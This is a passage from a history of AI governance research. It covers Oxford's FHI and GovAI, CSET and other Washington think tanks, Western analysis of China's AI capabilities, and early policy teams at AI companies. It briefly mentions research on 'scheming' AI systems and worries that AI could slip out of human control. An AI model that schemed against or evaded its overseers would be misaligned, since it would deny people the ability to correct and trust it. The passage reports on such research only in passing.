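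The two groups saw the same technology differently. When Google's photo software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, Google responded by removing the gorilla category. Dafoe's agenda gave this as an example of a local patch that would not make more advanced systems safe. A researcher at AI Now would have been more concerned with the people the mistake had insulted, and would have asked who had tested the product, whose faces were in the data and why the company could sell it in that condition.

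The groups moved a little closer together. In his lecture slides, Dafoe (2019) also listed competition policy, tax law and inequality among the near-term political challenges, and he later argued in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* that the field should have a broad scope. By then, though, the groups had different funders, journals and social circles.

### Disentanglement and intermediate goals

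Dafoe's agenda contained hundreds of questions but deliberately didn't rank them. He advised researchers to consider importance, tractability, neglect and their own strengths, and said that perhaps the simplest rule was to pick whatever most interested them and "start furiously working". This was sensible advice for talented researchers who already had a salary, but it gave funders and officials very little to act on.

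Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote the superintelligence paper, wrote in a September 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field's questions were so poorly defined and so mixed up with one another that most people couldn't usefully work on them. He said somebody first had to do "disentanglement research", which meant finding the right concepts, separating the questions and turning some of them into projects that other people could carry out. Bostrom was his model of someone good at this.

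For example, whether an AI company should publish its research depends on whether publication helps safety researchers more than reckless competitors, how far ahead the company is, and whether its competitors would discover the same thing anyway. A disentanglement researcher would separate these questions, and then an economist might study one and a computer scientist another. Flynn thought very few people had the talent for this, and that much practical policy work would have to wait until they had done it. He advised most other people to build expertise and get into positions where they could be useful later.

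In 2021, after four years of research, Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reported that the field still had no agreed intermediate goals, meaning nearer aims, such as a licensing law, that people pursue because they expect them to improve the eventual outcome. He thought the field still couldn't tell which of these goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm. This was disappointing, although remaining uncertain was probably better than confidently campaigning for the wrong law.

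In 2020 Dafoe had offered a more hopeful account of what AI governance research was for. He estimated that perhaps 80% of its value came from things other than answering particular questions, such as training people, bringing in experts from other fields, and giving thoughtful researchers authority and contacts. He called this the "field-building model". In the "product model", by contrast, research is valuable because it answers a particular question, as vaccine research does when it produces a vaccine.

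Dafoe's example was the failed attempt to put atomic weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger early. But nobody could have written a workable treaty in advance, because the negotiations depended on technical details, spies and the personalities involved. The leaders would have benefited from a group of experts whom they trusted and who had thought about the problem for years. Dafoe expected AI to be similar.

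This view is plausible, and many people from the early field did later advise governments and companies. But it is hard to test, because if most of a field's value lies in training and contacts, the field can look successful even when its research has settled very little. Dafoe also had a stake in it, since he was running a research group that trained people. And experts with access to power still need some idea of what to recommend.

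### Which questions of 2018 mattered?

The early texts correctly identified several major topics. Dafoe had included computing power among the inputs to measure, and Brundage and colleagues had asked whether special features in chips could restrict access or help with audits. Control of computing power later became one of the field's main topics, as did races to develop AI and the openness of research. In 2018, Dafoe observed that researchers still published most basic work on AI, and he thought this might change if AI came to seem dangerous or strategically important. By 2023, OpenAI was releasing almost no technical detail about how it had built its best model. Some researchers now also study the mistreatment of digital minds, which the superintelligence paper had raised.

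Some early judgments look less sound in hindsight. One reason Dafoe gave for hope about an agreement was that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship compared with the rivals in other arms races. But in October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The most serious omission was national regulation of AI companies. The agenda discussed an international safety agency and even a global monopoly on dangerous AI, but had almost nothing on what a national regulator should require before a company releases a model, how to test the model for dangerous abilities, or who should pay if it does harm. Its short passage on public opinion and regulation focused mainly on the risk of overreaction. The agenda probably assumed a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory, and gave less attention to the possibility that companies would sell steadily better general-purpose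 systems to the public for years. Calo, who doubted that AI threatened humanity's existence, had included safety and certification in his list in 2017.

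## Which universities housed the field, and in which disciplines?

Calo taught law and Dafoe had studied the causes of war, which probably explains much of the difference between their agendas. Discipline probably shaped the agendas of research centres too. The researchers working on AI governance included philosophers and political scientists at Oxford and Cambridge, lawyers at Harvard, computer scientists at Stanford and Princeton, and social scientists at New York University (NYU), and they tended to notice different problems. Much of the work then moved out of universities.

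### From a Yale research group to a think tank

GovAI began in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, where Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science. Open Philanthropy recommended gifts of $299,320 to Yale, which covered two full-time research assistants and part of the cost of Dafoe's work in Oxford. In 2017 he started the Governance of AI Program at FHI, which became the Center for the Governance of AI in 2018. The new name was partly a signal of ambition, since by GovAI's account it had only five full-time researchers.

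GovAI left Oxford in 2021, after Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at Alphabet's AI company, DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI could remain an Oxford centre only if he held posts at both, which the university ruled out. GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit because it would have much less administration to do and most of its members worked elsewhere. Sandberg says instead that GovAI wanted to escape the restrictions of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Both explanations may be true, but GovAI's is more specific and dates from the time of the move.

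A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, helped lead it. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the affected decisions, such as how to rank AI companies by responsibility. It had planned to keep Dafoe as co-leader, but when it relaunched, Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role that reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

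### Why did FHI close?

FHI stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money, and many of its researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Its staff had coined a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Early in the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for a larger version of an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. The project would have needed outside software engineers, and the university found it too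 difficult to accept the money.

In its few public comments, Oxford thanked FHI for an important contribution and said it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives the best account of what had annoyed the university, much of it based on the accounts of former FHI staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. More seriously, the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world, whatever form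 they took. Senior researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics.

In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university denied that the email had anything to do with FHI's closure. The email cannot have caused the original dispute, because the hiring freeze had started more than two years before the email became public. But the suspension left FHI without its director for months when its survival was already in doubt.

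The subject matter probably wasn't the main problem either. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very large questions but in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024.

### A survey of the American public

GovAI's political scientists also did conventional empirical research. In January 2019, GovAI published a survey of American attitudes to AI by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults in June 2018. It then selected 2,000 of them to match the population by gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance and, as GovAI explains in the appendix on methods, put their data and code online. The main results were:

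- 82% agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed.
- 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.
- 34% expected "high-level machine intelligence" to be bad for humanity, including 12% who thought it would be extremely bad and might cause extinction, while 26% expected it to be good.
- 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and 49% had this confidence in the US military. Facebook came last.

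The first figure is less informative than it looks, because hardly anyone would oppose careful management. Of 13 problems, respondents gave the highest combined ratings for likelihood and importance to surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy. These concerns resemble those in the report on malicious use and in AI ethics far more than those in Dafoe's agenda.

When Zhang and Dafoe told respondents about the risks of an arms race with China, support for spending more on military AI fell slightly. A message about AI's threat to humanity had no effect.

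The median respondent gave a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Machine learning researchers had given much later dates in the 2016 survey, though for a more demanding milestone. The public's guess seemed naive in 2019 and seems much less so now, but it is hard to give respondents much credit, since many had probably never considered the question.

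### What each discipline noticed

The centres closest to FHI were at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI to become the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016. Like FHI, both centres allowed philosophers to think about unprecedented events. Political scientists contributed theories about rivalry between states. In 2019 Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led a workshop at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore how competition over AI might unfold.

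Researchers trained in these subjects found it natural to ask what the United States might do if China were ahead, or what people should value if machines could do all the work. They had less to say about domestic questions, such as how a regulator should inspect a company or what happens when a welfare office buys bad software. Political science and international relations was the largest category in GovAI's list of its 2021 research, with seven works. FHI's place in a philosophy faculty made it harder to bring in other disciplines. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

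The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence brought in more critical scholars. Its Global Politics of AI Project is part of two programmes, one on the future of AI and one on narratives and justice. The Centre wants the project to "defuse harmful language" about international competition, so some of its researchers question the idea of an AI race, which political scientists elsewhere were trying to model.

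Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, part of the law school, had studied the internet since the 1990s. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues there compared 36 sets of AI principles and found eight common themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness. Lawyers are good at judging which existing rules apply to a new product, who could sue, and whether a principle is legally binding. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, which is too late for an extreme risk. A group of lawyers influenced by longtermism tried to fill this gap. Their organisation, the Legal Priorities Project, published a research agenda in 2021 and later became the Institute for Law and AI, which is independent of any university.

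Computer scientists had the advantage of being able to test whether a system did what its maker claimed. At Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan showed that a common error in using machine learning had led to exaggerated results in 17 scientific fields. The centre's founder, Ed Felten, had helped run the White House workshops on AI in 2016. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) opened in 2019. In its second annual report, Stanford HAI (2022) listed among its achievements a programme for European policymakers and progress towards a National Research Cloud, which would give academics computing power and data that only companies could otherwise afford.

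This approach works best on systems that already exist, because claims about machines nobody has built are harder to test. Good measurements also don't settle who should decide what happens next. Computer scientists often need companies' money or equipment. In 2025, Stanford HAI funded more than 50 projects through its programme for industry partners. Researchers funded this way may find it awkward to ask some questions about corporate power, even if the partners don't control the results.

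AI Now, at NYU, made those questions central. In 2018 Kate Crawford and the artist and researcher Vladan Joler traced an Amazon smart speaker from the mines that supplied its metals to the workers who labelled its data and the dumps where it would end up. Social scientists who do this kind of work study whom a system harms and who profits from it. They rely heavily on interviews, documents and fieldwork, which work very well for studying a benefits system but are of little use for studying a superintelligence. AI Now has also since become independent of its university.

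### Why did so much of the work leave universities?

Hiring was the most obvious reason. Universities mostly appoint people to a discipline. Sandberg complains that Oxford's rules also practically excluded anyone without a conventional academic career, which made it harder to hire people from under-represented groups. After leaving Oxford, GovAI reported more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes.

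The speed of publication also mattered. FHI's paper on superintelligence took four years to reach its final version, and an official drafting a law cannot wait that long. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the same pressure in AI safety more broadly. In it, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

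Career incentives also drew people away from universities. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers also believe they need to work at a company to study the newest models. In governance, a young researcher who wanted to influence a law could reasonably prefer a job in a ministry to several years of writing for political science journals.

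The drawback was less criticism from outsiders. Of the ten works that GovAI described in its 2018 report, only two had appeared in journals. Three were its own reports and two were unpublished manuscripts, including Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which a journal published the next year. *Transformer* argues that when researchers share funders, offices and friends, they can mistake agreement within the group for evidence. It cites a paper comparing studies of "scheming" AI systems with ape-language research from 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behavior.

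Peer review has problems too, since reviewers are unpaid and some now pass the work to a chatbot. The 2019 survey's advance plan and public data probably protected against error at least as well as two anonymous referees would have. A paper about a future international agency has no data to check, so it needs outside critics more. Leaving the university also meant losing some public trust, if the survey is right that Americans trusted university researchers more than technology companies.

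### Oxford and GovAI today

Oxford continued to study AI governance after it closed FHI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which is named after James Martin, the entrepreneur who funded FHI's first years. The initiative's directors have included Robert Trager, who previously led GovAI's work on strategic modelling, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. Its profile page for Allan Dafoe lists him as a visiting fellow, alongside his job at Google DeepMind.

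The initiative combines disciplines that FHI struggled to bring together. The Oxford Martin School lists papers on taxing AI use, international AI projects and automated testing of models. Its researchers also warned Parliament that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI because they believe existing measurements can't show whether AI is slipping out of human control.

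GovAI now calls itself a think tank, with offices in Washington and London, and more than 100 people a year take part in its full-time fellowships. Its eight research areas include the economics of AI, military uses of AI, and national regulation, which Dafoe's 2018 agenda barely covered. Recent projects include a study of when general-purpose AI could let drones operate autonomously in contested areas, and a survey of 185 officials about using AI at work. GovAI wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the question was no longer whether AI would transform the world but what decision-makers could do about it. It also planned to expand in Washington, where CSET and other security think tanks were already well established.

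## How did security think tanks and China specialists enter the field?

In 2018, very few of the people in Washington with opinions about AI and China could read both a Chinese policy document and a machine learning paper. Over the next few years, think tanks hired people who could, and a small group of China specialists, several of them connected with GovAI, translated what Chinese officials and researchers were writing. CSET, which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019, did the most to combine the two kinds of work. Helen Toner, one of its founders, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that people were surprised anyone wanted a whole organisation for security and emerging technology, and asked, "Like, four people?" CSET had 53 full-time staff three years after it opened.

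### The grant that created CSET

*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* announced that Open Philanthropy would give $55 million over five years to start the centre. This was more than 180 times what Open Philanthropy had given Yale for Dafoe's first research group. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) described the grant as the funder's largest up to then.

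Open Philanthropy was betting largely on Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports meat grown from cells. In 2007 he had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Few people had the trust of both intelligence officials and effective altruists, and ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, thinks CSET would not exist without Matheny.

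Most of Matheny's founding team came from government and security studies:

- Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.
- William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source unit.
- Ben Buchanan taught cybersecurity and international politics at Georgetown.
- Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control and cyber policy at the Pentagon.
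- Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces.
- Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy by way of nine months in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate.

Open Philanthropy justified its grant to CSET by distinguishing technological superiority from security. It took this distinction from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had written for CNAS. Danzig argued that having better technology than a rival doesn't prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system even though no single part would cause them. His example was the First World War. With AI, two countries might each install a sensible automated defence, and the two systems together might turn a false alarm into a battle. Open Philanthropy believed that people in national security focused too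 much on superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make such dangers much worse. It had already funded outreach about Danzig's report, and the CSET grant was its second and far larger investment in the argument.

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. It thought advanced AI might be too speculative for anyone to give useful advice yet, and that CSET might provoke premature, harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security problem. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

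Matheny left for a White House post in early 2021, and Murdick replaced him. Open Philanthropy had seen losing Matheny as a risk, but it increased its support that year, adding $8 million in January and $38.9 million over three years in August. CSET gave the August increase as $42 million. By either figure, CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 came to more than $100 million. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in the student newspaper The Hoya, Murdick called the first grant "basically a risk" and the new one a validation. The Hewlett Foundation became a second significant funder, giving $5 million over five years for research on AI and cybersecurity, according to CSET.

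The fear about regulation did not come true in CSET's first years. The laws its staff advised on mostly concerned defence, intelligence and support for the chip industry, not rules for AI companies.

### How did CSET work?

Georgetown University quoted Matheny at the launch as saying that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. CSET tried to supply it with better data than other think tanks had. In its review of its first three years, CSET describes how it turned a mass of scientific papers into something an official could use:

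1. Its data team merged six collections of papers in several languages and removed the duplicates.
2. They matched the different names of each organisation, so that, for example, a paper from DeepMind would count as one from Google.
3. They used a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to pick out the papers on AI.
4. They grouped papers that cited one another into clusters, which users can explore online as the Map of Science.

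An analyst could then see which topics were growing fastest and which countries were working on them. By early 2022 CSET held data on just under 240 million scholarly documents and more than 55 million patents. One of the six collections was a large Chinese database, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* notes that leaving it out could change the results of a count.

The results also depend on less obvious choices. If two researchers in Boston and one in Beijing write a paper together, one method credits each country with a whole paper, while another gives two thirds to the United States and a third to China. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* warns that which country appears to lead can depend on the crediting method, the definition of "highly cited", and whether the count covers all of computer science or only machine learning.

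Translation was just as important. CSET complained that foreign languages acted as a "soft encryption" on documents that anyone could otherwise read. By early 2022 it had translated 357 documents from China and Russia and published the 118 that copyright allowed online. The translations included a series of Chinese articles on 35 "stranglehold" technologies that China could not make for itself. Officials and outside researchers could also request translations. The manager of this work had spent 14 years at the CIA, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*.

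CSET's analysts put their findings into short papers and briefed decision-makers on them. By May 2020, eight months after CSET's first publications, they had given 200 briefings. Toner says officials valued the papers partly because they were public, which made them easier to share than classified reports. She says one of CSET's more influential products was a simple explanation of the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models, which helped a government agency decide which term to use in an important document.

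The best early example of this method was CSET's 2019 analysis of an estimate, then circulating in Washington, that China was spending $70 billion a year on AI research and development. CSET's analysts found that this was probably about ten times too high, though they couldn't establish an exact figure. Mark Lewis, a former senior research official at the Pentagon, recalled hearing in meetings that "according to CSET China is not 10 feet tall". CSET printed this praise in its own brochure, so it is weak evidence of influence. The correction was still valuable, because officials who believed the larger number would have misjudged what the United States needed to match.

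CSET did much less on the extreme risks that had motivated its main funder. In 2025 Toner, by then its interim head, said she came from the AI safety community but most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI was coming soon). That year CSET held a workshop on automating AI research, and its annual report for 2025 lists the security and governance of the most advanced AI as an area for expansion. Open Philanthropy had mostly paid for expertise on present-day technology, and that expertise might prove useful if the technology became much more dangerous.

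### CNAS, RAND, Brookings and Carnegie

Older think tanks had started work on AI before CSET opened. One was CNAS, which had close links to the Pentagon. In November 2017 it published *Battlefield Singularity*, in which Elsa Kania used articles by Chinese military scholars to argue that China's army saw AI as a "trump card" that could transform war. At a CNAS event the same month, Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, and Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company, called for an American strategy to answer China's. A few months later, CNAS also published Danzig's warning against the pursuit of superiority, the obvious response to alarm about China.

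RAND, which grew out of American air force research after the Second World War, approached AI through nuclear strategy. In 2018 its researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn examined how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. They worried more about computers finding missiles than launching them. A government might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis if AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to track, or if the government merely believed it did. Geist and Lohn were applying arms control reasoning from the 1960s to AI. Lohn later moved to CSET, and Matheny became RAND's president in 2022 and expanded its research on AI.

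Brookings had a broader programme, covering employment, regulation and trade as well as security. Its most distinctive contribution to this strand was a series of unofficial talks on military AI, begun in 2019 with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants included retired officers and diplomats, who could discuss possible limits on the technology without committing their governments.

In a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied the technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32, which made it harder to treat AI surveillance as purely a Chinese export.

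Of the five, CSET relied most on data and translation, and its long grant let staff spend years on a subject before Congress took an interest in it. Its study of the chip industry began this way. Toner says RAND now has a very large programme on technology and security, and CSIS, another Washington think tank, does more translation and data visualisation. She sees this as a success for CSET's model, though it also brings CSET more competition.

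### Reading what China had written

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI. It called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Within weeks Graham Webster, Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo and Kania had published a full English translation through New America, a Washington think tank. People who had been arguing about the plan from news reports could now read it in English. The translators' project, DigiChina, later moved to Stanford and still translates and explains Chinese technology policy.

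GovAI's main contribution came from Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student at Oxford who read Chinese. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) challenged four common beliefs. He showed that China's work on AI began before the 2017 plan, since the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund a month earlier. He also argued that the central government was not directing everything, because ministries, companies and local governments were pursuing their own interests, that Chinese scholars were discussing safety and ethics, and that China was not winning the AI race.

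To support this last claim, Ding built an "AI Potential Index", meant to estimate each country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He scored countries on four drivers of AI progress and gave the scores equal weight. For hardware, he averaged a country's share of semiconductor production (4% for China and 50% for the United States) with its share of the money invested in makers of one type of reprogrammable chip. For data, he used its share of the world's mobile phone users. For research, he used its AI experts and its presentations at a leading conference, and for business, the number of AI companies and the investment in them.

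| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index (average) | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half the capability of the United States and led only in data. Some people thought this lead would be decisive. Qi Lu, a senior executive at the Chinese search company Baidu, called data the "primary means of production". Ding tested the idea by asking how much extra weight data would need for the two countries to draw level, and answered that it would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers. His own figures actually imply a little more. If data has weight w and the others have weight 1, the scores are equal when

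20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

which gives w ≈ 5.2.

Ding called the index a first attempt and said the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. China's score depended heavily on the year he chose. Its share of investment in new AI companies had jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and its score would have been 14 if he had used the 2016 figure. The number of phone users is also a crude measure of data. But with the index, people who said China was ahead had to explain which driver they meant and how much it mattered.

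Ding also writes *ChinAI*, a newsletter he started in 2018 that The Wire China, a news magazine, calls indispensable. The newsletter features translations of Chinese writing about AI, much of it by journalists and researchers rather than officials. Government plans describe what leaders want to happen, so readers are more likely to learn that a project has failed from a Chinese journalist.

In 2020 MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published a talent tracker that recorded where researchers with papers accepted at a top machine learning conference in 2019 had studied and where they worked. Of the strongest group, 29% had taken their first degree in China, more than in any other country, but 59% worked in the United States. America's lead depended heavily on immigrants, many of them Chinese. When MacroPolo repeated the study with 2022 papers, China's share of first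 degrees had risen to 47%, and the share of researchers working in the United States had fallen to 42%. The change was large, though papers at one conference are an imperfect sample because companies increasingly keep their best work secret.

Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote MacroPolo's first analysis, later moved to Carnegie to study how China regulates AI. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy supported his project with $597,717 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*. Sheehan's 2023 paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* examined rules on recommendation algorithms, on faked or synthetic media and on generative AI. These required companies, among other things, to register certain algorithms with the government and label synthetic images. Sheehan traced the rules to scholars, journalists, companies and competing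 ministries as well as to party leaders. Changes to the draft rules on generative AI soon supported his account. The draft had required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could guarantee, and after criticism the regulators softened this to a duty to take effective measures. Much of the rules' content serves censorship, so other countries can't simply copy them. But Americans who argued that regulation would hand victory to an unregulated China now had to account for China having adopted binding rules first.

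Hardly any Chinese researchers had taken part in early Western discussions of AI safety. Ding counted one person from a Chinese institution among more than 150 at the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, and three among the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its letter against autonomous weapons. He credited some of his points about safety to Brian Tse. Tse also co-wrote an article for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, recommending that more of its readers become China specialists. In 2020 he founded Concordia AI in Beijing. It introduces foreign safety research to Chinese companies and academics, and reports in English on safety work in China. It also took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit. Because it is based in Beijing, Concordia probably can't say much against the Chinese government's uses of AI, including surveillance, but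 it can bring together people who would not come to a meeting run by an American security think tank.

### Was China ahead or behind?

As of late 2026, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the best closed American models are some months ahead. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise ranks the United States ahead in the most advanced models and computing power, and describes China as strong in engineering talent and cheap models.

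Ding was therefore right that China was behind in 2018, and his view of hardware has held up especially well. He expected China to take a long time to catch up in chips, "if it happens at all". But Chinese models did not remain far inferior, even though the index gave China "half the capability". The index measured resources, and a country with half the resources can still build nearly as good a model, particularly when it can learn from what others publish.

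Qi Lu's argument about data looks weaker because language models learned mainly from text that developers anywhere could collect from the internet. China's hundreds of millions of extra phone users therefore gave its companies little advantage. Ding had mentioned in 2018 that future AI might need less existing data, crediting the point to Toner.

Forecasts based on research papers correctly predicted that China would overtake the United States in highly cited AI research. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* predicted that this would happen soon. Dai's *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric* gave the expected dates as 2019 for the most-cited half of papers and 2020 for the most-cited tenth. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, with data up to 2022, shows that China did overtake the United States in the top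 tenth.

Yet that lead did not produce the best models, perhaps partly because of what the papers were about. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* found that China was strongest in computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while American researchers did a disproportionate share of the work on deep reinforcement learning and on transformers, the design behind modern language models. A simple count gives a paper on face recognition the same weight as one on transformers, which came to dominate the field.

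ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation policy, concluded in *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) that it was only a matter of time before China caught up or moved ahead. This may prove correct, but it is hard to test without a date. Ding has since shifted attention to whether countries put AI to use. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argued that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technology and a shortage of skilled workers. If he is right, a lead in models matters less than Washington tends to assume.

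### Was the "AI race" analysis or advocacy?

Some of the evidence for a race was solid. China's government had publicly declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Two professors who advised on its 2017 AI plan said officials had a "Sputnik moment" in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. A Chinese general in charge of military science warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

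Ding concluded that economic growth was the main immediate motive for China's AI policy, and that the Chinese army had no agreed view of AI in war. Some analysts also noticed that the 2017 plan, which had alarmed Americans, resembled reports from the Obama White House. Chinese officials may have partly modelled the plan on those reports.

In 2019, Toner thought talk of an arms race was premature. She compared AI to electricity, as CNAS later did, and thought it would be strange to ask which country would "get" electricity first. She told a congressional commission on China that trying to keep AI research inside the United States would fail, because researchers shared nearly all of it online, and that restrictions might drive the best researchers abroad. CSET's data supported her on immigration. More than 80% of foreign students who completed AI-related doctorates in the United States were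 still there five years later. She also correctly expected hacking to be an early security use of AI, because a program can practise on simulated systems and get quick feedback. Her point about openness is weaker now, because the leading American companies have become more secretive.

She also thought that AI researchers misunderstood the politics. Around 2017 they gave her technical reasons why there was no race with China. She recalls that American security officials had already decided to organise their work around competition with China, of which AI was only a small part, so these arguments seemed irrelevant to them. The idea of a race came largely from outside AI governance, and the field had to respond to it whether or not it described the technology well.

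Toner said in 2025 that the American AI industry was using competition with China to justify everything from faster permits for data centres to avoiding regulation. According to the policy journal American Affairs, Americans widely see the race as a sprint to AGI, while senior people in China think about the technology's potential quite differently. It isn't clear, then, that the two countries are racing towards the same goal. At a recent discussion, Toner found that even the Chinese organisers disagreed on whether to talk only about superintelligence or about AI development more broadly.

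CSET's recent work combines analysis with advocacy. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, its researchers read thousands of requests for bids that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. They found that the army was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American hardware. This is much better evidence of military demand than a general's speech. In April 2026, CSET used it to argue for restrictions in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). But the bid requests can't show how much harm a ban would prevent or whether it would push China to develop its own chips sooner, and the case for a ban depends on both.

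## What did policy research teams inside AI companies do before 2023?

From about 2017, a few AI companies employed their own policy researchers. These researchers could study a model months before its release and argue with the people deciding whether to release it, but they depended on the company for their jobs. CSET and other think tanks worked mostly from public documents and usually couldn't examine a new model until after the company that built it had made that decision.

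### The teams and the Partnership on AI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, became its policy director, and Miles Brundage joined from FHI in 2018. Their team helped write the 2018 report on malicious use of AI and advised on what OpenAI should publish. Others at OpenAI measured how fast the computing power used to train AI was growing.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, the company promised that if another careful project with good aims came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The promise was unusual for a company, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough.

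DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set up DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017, with Bostrom among its outside advisers. DeepMind's ethics researchers mostly studied the effects of AI on the people who use it or are subject to it. In 2021, for example, Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks from language models, including discrimination, false information and lost jobs. Dafoe arrived the same year and built a separate team for the governance of advanced AI. Outsiders can't easily judge such a team, because much of its work is private advice to the company's managers.

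Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and several others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. That year Clark and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, proposed that governments measure the abilities and effects of AI systems themselves instead of relying on what companies told them. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic warned that a developer may not know what a new model can do until people are using it. Models get steadily better at predicting text as they get larger, but a particular ability, such as arithmetic, can appear suddenly.

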